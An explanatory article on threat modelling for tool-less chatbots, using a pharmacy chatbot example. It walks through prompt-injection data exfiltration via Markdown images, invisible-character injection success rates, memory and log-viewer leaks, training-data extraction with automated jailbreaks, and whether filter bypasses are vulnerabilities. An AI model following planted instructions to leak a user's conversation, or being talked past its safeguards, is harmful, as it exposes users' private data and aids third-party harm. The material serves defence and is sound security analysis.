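# Threat modelling for language models that have no tools or data access: filter bypass and indirect misuse

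## What is a text-only language model, and what does threat modelling ask about it?

A text-only language model is a conversational AI system that receives and returns text and has no tools, database, command line or network access. It can draft a complaint to a landlord but cannot send it. It can contribute to harm only if a person or another system uses what it wrote. Threat modelling is the part of security work that tries to find such harms before they happen. A threat model describes what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it, how, and with what consequence. Engineers developed the method for ordinary software, where the usual worry is an intruder who reads or changes something. That worry applies poorly to a chatbot that stores nothing and can change nothing.

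### The parts of the system

A text-only language model is built around its weights, a very large set of numbers that are fixed in training and do not change during a conversation. Software uses the weights and the text so far to compute a likely next token (a word or part of one), adds it to the text and repeats. During a conversation, the model can use only its weights and that text.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the text as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source: OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model or a tool. The application sets the roles, so a user can imitate a message from the developer but cannot give it the developer's role. A tool is a program that the model can call only if a message from OpenAI or the developer lists it. To call it, the model writes a message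 addressed to the tool, the surrounding software runs the program, and the result comes back as another message. Without the list and the software that runs the calls, a message addressed to a tool is just more text. "Text-only" therefore describes how a model is installed, since the same weights can run in a plain chat window or in an agent that sends email.

Three parties influence the model's output. The provider trains the model and usually hosts it. The operator builds a product on it and writes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The user sends messages to the model. OpenAI ranks their instructions in that order and gives quoted or untrusted text no authority by default. It also concedes that a model behind a developer's application cannot determine whether a separate user exists or what that user does with the output.

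Content filters are safeguards meant to stop harmful output, and there are two main kinds. The first is refusals trained into the model. After general training, the provider trains the model further on example answers and on human judgements of which answer is better, until it declines certain requests. The second is classifiers, separate models that read the user's message or the model's answer and block what looks harmful. An operator can add its own restrictions in the system prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that classifiers can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor, so combining filters helps less than one might hope. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) states in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place.

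### Bypass and prompt injection

A bypass, or jailbreak, is an input or series of inputs that makes a model produce what its filters were meant to block. The user is the attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in text the model will read, and the model follows them against the interest of the user or operator. NIST distinguishes the two by who mounts the attack, and notes that prompt injection often harms the user. Microsoft makes the same distinction in a post on jailbreaks.

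In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a company that uses a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application. This can work because the model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It receives both as tokens and predicts the next one. David C argues that this may never have a complete fix, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can always trick into misusing its powers.

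People use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined it in 2022, applies it whenever an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, including when the text comes from a user trying to override the developer's instructions. The two attacks also overlap, because many applications keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and overriding the prompt removes those rules. The narrower sense, where the text comes from a third party and the user is the victim, is more useful for a threat model because it separates two cases with different victims and remedies.

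Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, rates injection as far more serious in general than jailbreaking because it targets applications that hold private data and can act. He thinks the risk is limited when an application can do neither, such as a translation app that someone might make talk like a pirate. Filter bypass therefore becomes the main concern for a text-only model, but some injection risk remains. Willison describes an attack in which planted instructions lead the model to ask the user to carry private data to the attacker's website, so the user does what a tool would otherwise have done.

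### Four questions about a pharmacy

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent years on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduces threat modelling to four questions. They are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer general questions about opening hours, storing medicines and common side effects. The chain is the operator and rents the model from a provider. The chatbot has no login, tools or customer data. Its system prompt contains the chain's public information and an instruction to refer questions about individual prescriptions to a pharmacist.

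"What are we working on?" calls for a sketch. A customer's message goes from the browser to the chain's server, which joins it to the system prompt and passes both to the provider. An input classifier reads the message, the model writes an answer, an output classifier reads the answer, and the customer sees it. On a sketch like this the analyst marks four things:

- **Assets**, the things worth protecting. Here they are customers' health, their trust in the answers, the chain's reputation and its bill from the provider. Microsoft, in its guidance on threat modelling for AI, counts user safety and trust as assets alongside data, and warns that teams tend to under-protect the abstract ones.
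- **Adversaries**, the people who might want to cause harm or would accept it. One may want a blocked answer, another an embarrassing screenshot. A seller of supplements might plant text on a page that customers are likely to paste into the chat. Some harms need no adversary at all.
- **Entry points**, the places where outside input gets in. The chatbot has one, the chat box, and pasted documents come through it too.
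- **Trust boundaries**, the places where input passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. One lies between browser and server, another between server and provider. One would want a third inside the prompt, between the chain's instructions and the customer's words, and that is the boundary current models do not enforce.

The question "What can go wrong?" takes the most work, and most of the rest of this example is about it. The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, deliberately does not phrase this as "how do we fix it", because fixing is only one option. A team can mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer a risk. The pharmacy might mitigate wrong answers about doses by checking the output, or eliminate them by preventing the chatbot from discussing doses. It can accept the risk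 that someone will make the chatbot talk like a pirate. It can also buy insurance to transfer part of the cost of a claim.

The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, sets the standard at "good enough" and favors continuous refinement over a single delivery. Continuous refinement matters for language models because, as NIST notes, an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and the result may change when someone finds a new attack or the model becomes more capable.

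### STRIDE, letter by letter

Analysts often work through the second question with STRIDE, a Microsoft mnemonic for six kinds of threat. To help developers there get from a diagram to a list of threats, Shostack used a chart that pairs each kind with the security property it violates. The company had previously asked developers to brainstorm, which worked less well. The table applies the six kinds to two versions of the pharmacy, an imagined one with tools and customer records and the text-only one.

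| Threat | Property it violates | With tools and records | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone or something else | Authentication | A stranger poses as a customer and orders a repeat prescription | A user can claim to be a pharmacist, but there is no account to enter; a franker answer is the most it can win |
| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Hidden text in an email makes the model alter a delivery address | There is no stored record to alter; hidden text in a pasted page can still distort an answer |
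| Repudiation: denying an action | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having placed an order | There are no orders, but the chain and a customer may disagree about what the chatbot wrote |
| Information disclosure: exposing something to people with no right to see it | Confidentiality | The model reveals another customer's prescriptions | There are no prescriptions to reveal; the system prompt can leak |
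| Denial of service: blocking or degrading the service | Availability | A flood of requests holds up orders | A flood of requests silences the chatbot or runs up the bill |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining capabilities without authorisation | Authorisation | A user gets the model to run commands on the chain's database | There are no commands to run |

Of the STRIDE threats, only denial of service applies almost unchanged to a text-only model. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, includes token wasting in its STRIDE analysis and scores it with a standard severity formula. Token wasting would raise costs for an operator who pays by the token, though limits on requests per user prevent much of it. The chain can reduce disclosure by keeping secrets out of the system prompt, and can resolve disputes over what the chatbot wrote by keeping a log.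 Spoofing and tampering can only cause a bad answer in one conversation. The serious entries in the third column all depend on the model being connected to something else. David C makes this point about injection, arguing that once a model can call tools, the damage can be as bad as if the attacker had been given those tools directly.

The elevation of privilege row is the hardest to apply. Shostack's definition is broad enough to cover a filter bypass, since the user gets output that nobody authorised. But the user gains no access to any machine, account or file, and specialists disagree about whether a bypass counts as a security vulnerability.

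### Harms with no letter

A driver or a parent might ask the pharmacy's chatbot which common medicines cause drowsiness, and so might someone who means to sedate another person without their knowledge. The chain built the chatbot to answer such questions, and all three people get the same accurate answer. Nobody has impersonated anyone, changed anything, read anything private or exceeded their permissions, and the service has stayed up. The person at risk may never have opened the website.

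STRIDE has no category for harm to people outside a system that is working as built. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) describes STRIDE as a finer-grained version of confidentiality, integrity and availability, seen from the attacker's side. Those three are properties of a system, so STRIDE covers a harm only when someone breaks one of them.

Threat modelling from an attacker's viewpoint also misses ordinary errors, because they involve no attacker. Suppose the chatbot confidently gives the wrong dose of a children's painkiller, and a father follows its advice. OpenAI lists incorrect medication dosages among its examples of execution errors, where a model understands the task but still gets it wrong. Microsoft includes overreliance on incorrect answers among the human-centred risks that traditional threat models often overlook.

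Several researchers have adapted STRIDE to AI. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) summarises the work of Mauri and Damiani, who added assets from data collection, training and deployment. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their own adaptation on a deployed chatbot and cut the share of successful attacks from 80% to 15% in a sandbox. That reduction is useful, but even stopping every attack would not have helped with the question about drowsiness, because that question is not an attack on the chatbot.

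NIST comes closer to filling this gap. It adds "misuse enablement" to the attacker's three usual goals of breaching availability, integrity and privacy. This means deliberately getting round restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, such as those meant to prevent output that could harm others. The category covers filter bypass and allows for a victim outside the system. But it applies only when someone gets round a restriction, which the person asking about medicines that cause drowsiness did not do.

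### Three routes to harm

Threat modelling for a text-only model is more practical if it starts from the harm and traces how the model's text contributed to it. One route is direct use, in which a user bypasses the filters, obtains an answer the filters were meant to block and acts on it. How much this matters depends on uplift, which is how much the answer raises the user's chance of completing the harmful task compared with the best alternative already available to them. A pharmacy chatbot that repeats a warning printed on every packet, for example, provides very little uplift.

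Indirect misuse doesn't require bypassing a filter. Each output looks acceptable, and the harm comes from how someone combines the outputs or from how a person, model or program uses them next. The drowsiness question is one example. Another is decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, then combines the answers. A filter that judges one message at a time may classify every message correctly and still fail to prevent the misuse.

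The remaining route is later exploitation, where the harm occurs after the conversation has ended, or after the system or its surroundings have changed since the assessment. For example, a customer posts the chatbot's advice on a parents' forum, and a stranger follows it a year later, after the official guidance has changed. Or the pharmacy connects the chatbot to its prescription system and doesn't update the assessment, even though most of the last column of the table is no longer true.

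## Does a chatbot without tools or databases really have no access to anything?

The model inside a text-only chatbot cannot reach files, networks or other people's data, but the application around it often can. The web page that displays the answers has an internet connection, and the server that assembles the prompt may add saved notes from earlier conversations. The model's weights also retain some of its training text. If the pharmacy chain says its chatbot "has no access to anything", an analyst should check that claim separately for the chat window, pasted text, memory, the system prompt and the weights.

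### The chat window

Most chat applications display answers using Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. If the model puts asterisks around a word, the customer sees italics. If it writes an image reference, the customer sees a picture, because the browser fetches the file from the web address in the reference without asking. An attacker can use this to get text out of a conversation:

1. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page that a customer pastes into the chat.
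2. The model follows them and writes an image reference. The address points to the attacker's server and has part of the conversation added at the end.
3. The customer's browser requests the image, which sends the whole address to that server.
4. The server logs the address, and the attacker reads the conversation text in the log.

The model only writes text, and the browser makes the connection. The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the customer may notice nothing. A link can also carry text out, but normally someone has to click it. The security firm PromptArmor points out that when people use an AI system through Slack or Telegram, no click may be needed, because these apps fetch link previews automatically.

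The software engineer Roman Samoilenko demonstrated the image leak on ChatGPT's web version in 2023. His attack, described in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, used a website that secretly added instructions to whatever a visitor copied from it. He could also make the leak continue through later answers. The attack did not always work, even with the same instructions. He could obtain earlier messages and code fairly easily, but passwords and access keys were very difficult to get.

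The security blog Embrace The Red reported the same problem to Microsoft and OpenAI that April. Microsoft had fixed it in Bing Chat by mid-June, according to the timeline in the blog's *Bing Chat*, by adding a content security policy, a browser-enforced limit on which servers a page may contact. OpenAI's first fix came in December and was partial. The web version of ChatGPT began checking each image address with an OpenAI server before loading the image, but it still loaded some images from arbitrary sites, and the iPhone app lacked the check, according to the blog's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.

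OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule that OpenAI now uses. ChatGPT fetches an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already seen that exact address in public. An address made up during a conversation to carry private text would not be in the crawler's index, so ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. A list of trusted sites would be weaker because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. The rule still allows small leaks because the choice between indexed addresses can reveal a few characters. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* nevertheless calls the rule a significant improvement, and warns that OpenAI's own developers may not apply it everywhere.

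That warning also applies to two other cases. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes a test on HuggingChat, a chat application from the AI company Hugging Face. The tester uploaded quarterly financial figures, added a web page of customer reviews and asked how to respond to a bad review. Hidden instructions in the page made the model write an image reference containing the figures, and the browser sent the figures out. PromptArmor reported the problem on December 1, 2025, and published its findings after receiving no reply.

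The other case affected applications that had already blocked such images. For *OpenAI API Logs*, PromptArmor built a mock banking application that caught the malicious answer and did not display it. But when a developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image and sent out the customer's identity and financial details. Screeners for OpenAI closed the report as "not applicable" in December 2025. OpenAI reopened it in January 2026 and indicated that a fix was underway. An operator that displays answers as plain text therefore still has to check whether the tools its staff use to read them load images.

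OpenAI also offers a more cautious setting called Lockdown Mode, which it released to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts from June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting limits or turns off features including live web access, file downloads and images in answers. This brings ChatGPT closer to a text-only system, but researchers at the security firm Check Point bypassed it through a feature that previews web pages inside the chat. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the flaw could expose chats in the desktop app without a click. OpenAI fixed it on September 18, 2026. The flaw was in ordinary application code, so training the model better would not have removed it.

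The severity of such a leak depends partly on what the victim has to do. In its severity tables for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything, and as "important" if the user has to click. If the pharmacy builds its own chat page, ChatGPT's protections will not cover it, but the pharmacy can prevent most of these leaks by displaying plain text, or by blocking images from outside servers and showing the full address of any link.

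### Pasted text with hidden instructions

The image leak works only if the attacker can also get instructions to the model, and for a text-only model these usually arrive in something the user pastes or uploads. The instructions may be in plain English in the middle of a long page, or in special characters that a screen does not display but the model still receives as tokens.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow invisible instructions. Graves hid an instruction in each of 30 trivia questions to give a different, wrong answer. He tested five models, with and without a tool for running code, and varied how much the system prompt revealed about the hidden text. Across 8,308 outputs, he counted how often a model gave only the hidden answer. The figures below combine all the conditions with hidden text.

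| Model | Without tools | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helped because a model could write a short program to decode the characters. Even the figures without tools overstate the risk from a stranger's web page, because they include tests in which the system prompt explained the encoding, and a stranger cannot normally write a chatbot's system prompt. Without tools or an explanation, no model followed the hidden text more than 1.1% of the time.

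The security firm FireTail ran similar tests in 2025 and found larger differences between products. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. Graves tested only OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the two results are compatible, and his low figures may not apply to other providers. Google declined to fix Gemini. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that the company considers the attack social engineering and therefore the user's responsibility. I find that hard to accept when the user cannot see the text. An operator can also remove the invisible characters before they reach the model.

 

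Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character would break some Indic scripts and emoji, so a filter should target the patterns that carry hidden messages. Such a filter won't catch instructions in ordinary words, which the model can read without decoding, and the 1.1% figure does not measure how often those succeed. Injected text leaks nothing by itself, but it can expose the conversation to an outsider if the chat window also provides a way to send data out.

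### Saved memory and conversation history

A chatbot's weights are fixed, so it can remember a customer's allergy only if the application stores that information and adds it to later prompts. An application that does this has a database, even if the model cannot query it.

Stored text makes a leak worse because it gives the attacker more to take and can keep the attack going. In 2023, ChatGPT gained custom instructions, which it adds to every conversation. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* showed that an attacker who got a malicious instruction saved there could receive data from each new turn through the image leak. The Hacker News (2025) later reported seven weaknesses, found by the security firm Tenable, that could expose users' saved memories and chat histories. OpenAI had fixed some of them before the report.

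Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on ChatGPT that could keep sending out a user's conversations after the first intrusion. The attack entered through connected services such as email, which a text-only chatbot lacks, but the attacker could also take chat history and memories stored in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December 2025, about three months after Radware reported it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

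An attacker can also reach a victim's conversation history without influencing the model's answers to the victim. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Parameter used an ordinary shared ChatGPT conversation to run their own code in the account of whoever opened it. The code could list the victim's conversations, read private ones and send their contents to an outside server. The attack combined two features, an interactive graph and a page preview, that looked harmless separately. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 26, 2026.

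The surest remedy is to store nothing. The pharmacy's chatbot has little need for memory, so the chain could delete each conversation when it ends, but then it would have no log to settle disputes over what the chatbot wrote. If the chain does keep a log, it should treat it as customer data, with access controls and a deletion date. An application that does need memory should keep each user's notes separate, let users see and delete them, and prevent pasted text from creating new notes without approval.

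### The system prompt

Users can often get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, and two large providers do not treat this as a security problem. Microsoft does not list it as a vulnerability, whether someone extracts the prompt through the chat or in some other way. Anthropic takes the same view in its account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. It does not try to prevent this, and it publishes its own system prompts.

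An operator should therefore write its system prompt as if customers and competitors will read it. Suppose the pharmacy includes a staff discount code in its prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it. A customer who obtains the code can use it at the checkout, and the provider may well reject a report about the leak because it never promised to prevent such leaks. Including a password or access key would be worse, since it could give someone access to a system that the chatbot cannot reach.

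Telling the model more firmly to keep a secret is a weak remedy. The chain should keep codes and keys on its server, outside the prompt, and have ordinary software check who may use them. The same applies to rules that work only while customers don't know them. If disclosing the prompt would cause only some embarrassment, the chain can accept that risk.

### The weights as a data store

Training leaves some text in the weights almost word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding particular training sequences in the weights, so that the model gives them very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce such a sequence. In the standard test, the model receives the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training sequence, and extraction succeeds if it produces the next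 50 exactly.

That test is hard to pass. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, and the software picked tokens according to those probabilities, the model would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). At 99% per token, it would succeed about 60% of the time. A model that often passes has therefore stored the passage in some form. The test can miss text that the model reproduces with small changes.

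In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a simple bypass to make ChatGPT output passages from its training data verbatim. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that they later developed two methods that worked at large scale through public interfaces. Providers have since added safeguards against this kind of leak.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well such safeguards work in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked for the continuation and, if the model complied, kept asking for more. They measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word passages. Without any bypass, they extracted 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3.

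The other two models refused at first, so the researchers used an automated bypass that submits variations of a request until one succeeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied after 258 attempts and produced 95.8% of the novel. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter, about 4% of the book. These are each model's best results, obtained under different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models by safety. The team also chose mainly books that an earlier study found another model had heavily memorised, and most of its experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

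A famous novel probably appears in training data many times, which makes it easier to memorise than one customer's letter. But models can still reveal personal details. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, a small open model, 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different real addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers checked each address against that data because a model asked for an email address will usually write something that looks like one, and counting every plausible address would overstate the leak.

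The risk increases if an attacker can influence the training data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which someone adds text to the training data to make the model memorise another record that the attacker has never seen. The attack extracted the target record in up to 100% of attempts on language models. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model, stopped it. A second attack in the paper got past this defence, but it required measuring the model's errors directly, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. These attacks would matter to the pharmacy if it ever trained a model on customer chats, because customers write part of that data.

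Some attacks recover information without reproducing any text. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. If an addiction clinic trained a model on its patients' messages, confirming that someone's message was there would reveal that the person had been a patient. Attribute inference fills in a missing detail of a record that the attacker partly knows. Property inference reveals something about the data as a whole, such as the share of records from a sensitive group. In model extraction, also called model theft, an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy that behaves like it. This mainly harms the provider, and removing the model's tools does not prevent it, since the attacker needs only answers.

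Microsoft rates these disclosures by how sensitive the exposed information is. It also considers how easy the attack is to carry out, and counts an attack only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the result.

| What the attacker obtains | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A missing detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
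| A copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights, or a working copy | Critical | Important | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

By this measure, extracting nearly all of a published novel would probably rate low, because anyone can buy the book. It may still infringe copyright, which the table does not cover. The Enron addresses were public too. Both experiments show that extraction is possible, but a leak of one confidential medical record would rate higher than either. The simplest protection is to leave such records out of training. If an operator needs to train on them, removing duplicates, using differential privacy and blocking output that matches known private text can reduce the risk.

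### Checks before calling a system "no access"

- Put an image and a link from a test server into an answer, then open it everywhere people might read it, including phone apps, shared pages, previews and staff log viewers. Any request that reaches the server without a click is a way out.
- Paste in a document with visible and invisible instructions, and inspect what reaches the model.
- List everything the application adds to a prompt or stores afterwards, and confirm that one user's text cannot appear in another's conversation.
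- Read the system prompt as if it were public, and move any secrets elsewhere.
- Find out what data trained the model, including any later training on customer conversations, and how sensitive it is.
- Test network isolation directly. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found a route to the internet from a part of ChatGPT that was meant to be isolated.
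- Repeat these checks whenever the application gains a feature, even one as minor as a graph or a page preview.

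## Is getting past a content filter a security vulnerability?

Suppose two researchers report problems with the pharmacy chain's chatbot. One has found that a pasted web page can make a customer's browser send the conversation to a stranger. The other has got the chatbot to answer a question that its content filters should have blocked. Any security team would recognise the leak as a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets someone break a system's security, but specialists disagree about whether the filter bypass is one too. The label largely determines which team reads the report, whether anyone has to fix the problem and whether the company pays the researcher.

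### The case against

In the leak, an attacker takes something that belongs to somebody else, whereas in a bypass of a text-only model the attacker is also the user. Nobody loses an account or any data, and only the person who asked gets the answer.

Microsoft made its version of this argument in a 2024 post, saying that a jailbreak is a technique and that its severity should depend entirely on what it makes possible. Harmful text shown to a single user is an isolated incident with limited harm. A jailbreak that triggers automated actions or shows content to other people is more serious.

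Microsoft now applies separate rules to security and content. It rates the severity of a security vulnerability by its effect on security, such as whether an attacker can take another user's data. It gives content reports no severity rating and decides only whether they are in scope for investigation. To decide, it considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. Content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is in scope only if it includes information that the public cannot easily get.

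The same split determines who earns a reward. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays researchers $250 to $30,000 for a qualifying flaw. It normally pays nothing for a content issue, or for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It also excludes cases where the model only appears to run code. A text-only model can easily mislead researchers in this way, because it can write convincing command output without having a command line. Researchers can still report harmful content through the same portal by choosing "AI derived harm".

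This argument describes a text-only bypass accurately, but it doesn't settle whether the bypass is a vulnerability. The attacker who exploits an ordinary security flaw is often a legitimate user too. If a customer of the pharmacy's online shop can change the price at the checkout, the chain has a vulnerability because someone other than the customer bears the loss, even though the customer never touched anyone else's account. The person harmed by a filter bypass may be outside the system, so counting breached accounts will miss them.

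Microsoft partly accounts for harm to third parties in its own rules, since it asks whether information about weapons is new to the public because a reader might use it to harm others. Severity should depend on consequences, and that principle would justify a high rating for some bypasses. But Microsoft rates only the consequences for the system and its users, not those for everyone else.

Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, gave a different reason for companies' indifference. Attackers take the easiest route, and they have little reason to keep outwitting a commercial filter when they can download a capable open model from which someone has already removed the refusals. This still holds wherever an open model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. He also argued that a bypass revealed little that people couldn't find through search engines or textbooks, though he expected that to change as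 models improved. That argument is weaker now. OpenAI and Anthropic offer tens of thousands of dollars for certain bypasses, which would make little sense if the answers behind their filters could always be found with a search engine.

### The case for

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, emphasise the people a bypass can hurt. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to bypass filters so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Most victims of such attacks would never have used the chatbot, though the training does not prove that a chatbot made any attack succeed.

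Providers also present some filters as security controls. Anthropic describes the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model as cybersecurity safeguards and publishes a list of what they should block, including ransomware and sabotage of power and water systems. A researcher who gets past them has shown that a security control can fail to block what its provider says it should.

One reply is that nobody promised the filter couldn't be bypassed. Microsoft advises developers to assume that any generative model could be susceptible to jailbreaking, and to limit the resulting damage. That advice works well for an agent, because a developer can remove its permissions, but a text-only model has none, so more of the protection depends on the filter.

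The strongest evidence for treating bypasses as vulnerabilities is that one technique can work on many companies' products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has collected vulnerability reports and coordinated fixes between companies since 1988, published two such techniques in April 2025 in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (note VU#667211). One bypass affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and the other affected seven of them. Nearly identical wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

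CERT/CC considered the bypasses "of low severity on their own", but warned that a motivated attacker was more likely to exploit them because they were systemic, and that a well-known service could hide what the attacker was doing. A bypass can therefore be of low severity for one answer and still add to a higher risk across the industry, which a company will miss if it assesses only its own product.

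CERT/CC had notified most of the vendors on March 6, seven weeks before it published. The note includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which had concluded that the model made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reported example, so no real information had leaked. DeepSeek therefore considered this a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the services affected by both bypasses, but its vendor table marks the company "not affected" by one and "unknown" for the other. CERT/CC received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. According to the note, various vendors had altered their services to prevent the bypasses, but it does not name them.

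If DeepSeek checked correctly, it was right about the leak, because a made-up system prompt discloses nothing. Its distinction between a jailbreak and an architectural flaw is less convincing. When nearly identical wording works on products from several companies, the cause is probably something the models share, such as how developers train them to refuse, rather than one company's mistake.

### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify a bypass

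NIST comes closest to treating a bypass as a distinct kind of security failure. It puts jailbreaking under misuse enablement, a goal it added to the usual three for attackers. It reasons that people often use the same techniques to get around restrictions on different models and for different kinds of misuse. A taxonomy can therefore classify the techniques without settling which uses are harmful.

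NIST classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's primary user and only needs to send it queries. NIST also distinguishes universal attacks, which work on many separate queries, from transferable ones, which work on models other than the one they were discovered on. The bypasses that CERT/CC published were transferable. The more universal an attack on a text-only model is, the more kinds of blocked answer an attacker can get. If the attack also transfers to other companies' models, those companies need to know about it.

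MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its entry on bypasses, *LLM Jailbreak*, lists two purposes. In defence evasion, the attacker gets past the model's guardrails to obtain information or harmful content. In privilege escalation, the attacker makes the model call tools or act on their behalf. Only defence evasion applies to a text-only model, and it fits poorly. ATLAS defines it as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but a user who talks a model out of refusing hasn't necessarily avoided detection. MITRE also counts changing an open model's weights as a jailbreak, whereas NIST lists that separately.

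OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, puts jailbreaks under prompt injection in its 2026 list of the top ten risks for language model applications, according to TechFeed. Its 2025 entry explicitly called jailbreaking a form of prompt injection, as Real Python notes. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten 2026 headings, with prompt injection first and no separate category for filter bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the prompt injection heading covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones, and harmful content is among the possible results.

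Prompt injection's top ranking is weak evidence about bypasses. Practitioners' votes count for about 75% of the ranking and incident data for the other 25%, TechFeed reports. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the list. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but incidents would also be scarce if practitioners overestimated the danger. The category also covers both users who try to bypass filters and third parties who attack users, and the ranking doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each.

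The merged category also affects OWASP's advice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers the most effective approach to be assuming the model's instruction boundary will fail, and limiting what the model can do and what its output can reach. This suits an agent, or a chatbot whose answers load images from outside servers, but it does little about a bypass whose output reaches a person who wanted it. An analyst who uses the OWASP list for a text-only model should therefore split the prompt injection entry in two.

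### Who pays for a bypass

Companies don't have to accept reports of filter bypasses, even when a catalogue lists them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of bypasses, but only in biology and mainly for universal bypasses, which are single techniques that unblock a whole class of harmful requests. These terms come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and from an announcement in which OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward and made its programme ongoing. Google excludes jailbreaks from the reward programme it launched in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

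| Company | Reward for a bypass | Conditions | Other ways to report one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50,000 for a universal biology bypass; possible smaller awards for partial success | Application and non-disclosure agreement | None for bypasses in its public safety programme |
| Anthropic | Up to $35,000 for a new universal biology bypass | Application and non-disclosure agreement | A public form for universal biology bypasses; an open, unpaid programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 |
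| Google | None | Not applicable | Feedback buttons and legal forms inside its products |
| Microsoft | Normally none | Not applicable | The security portal, as "AI derived harm" |

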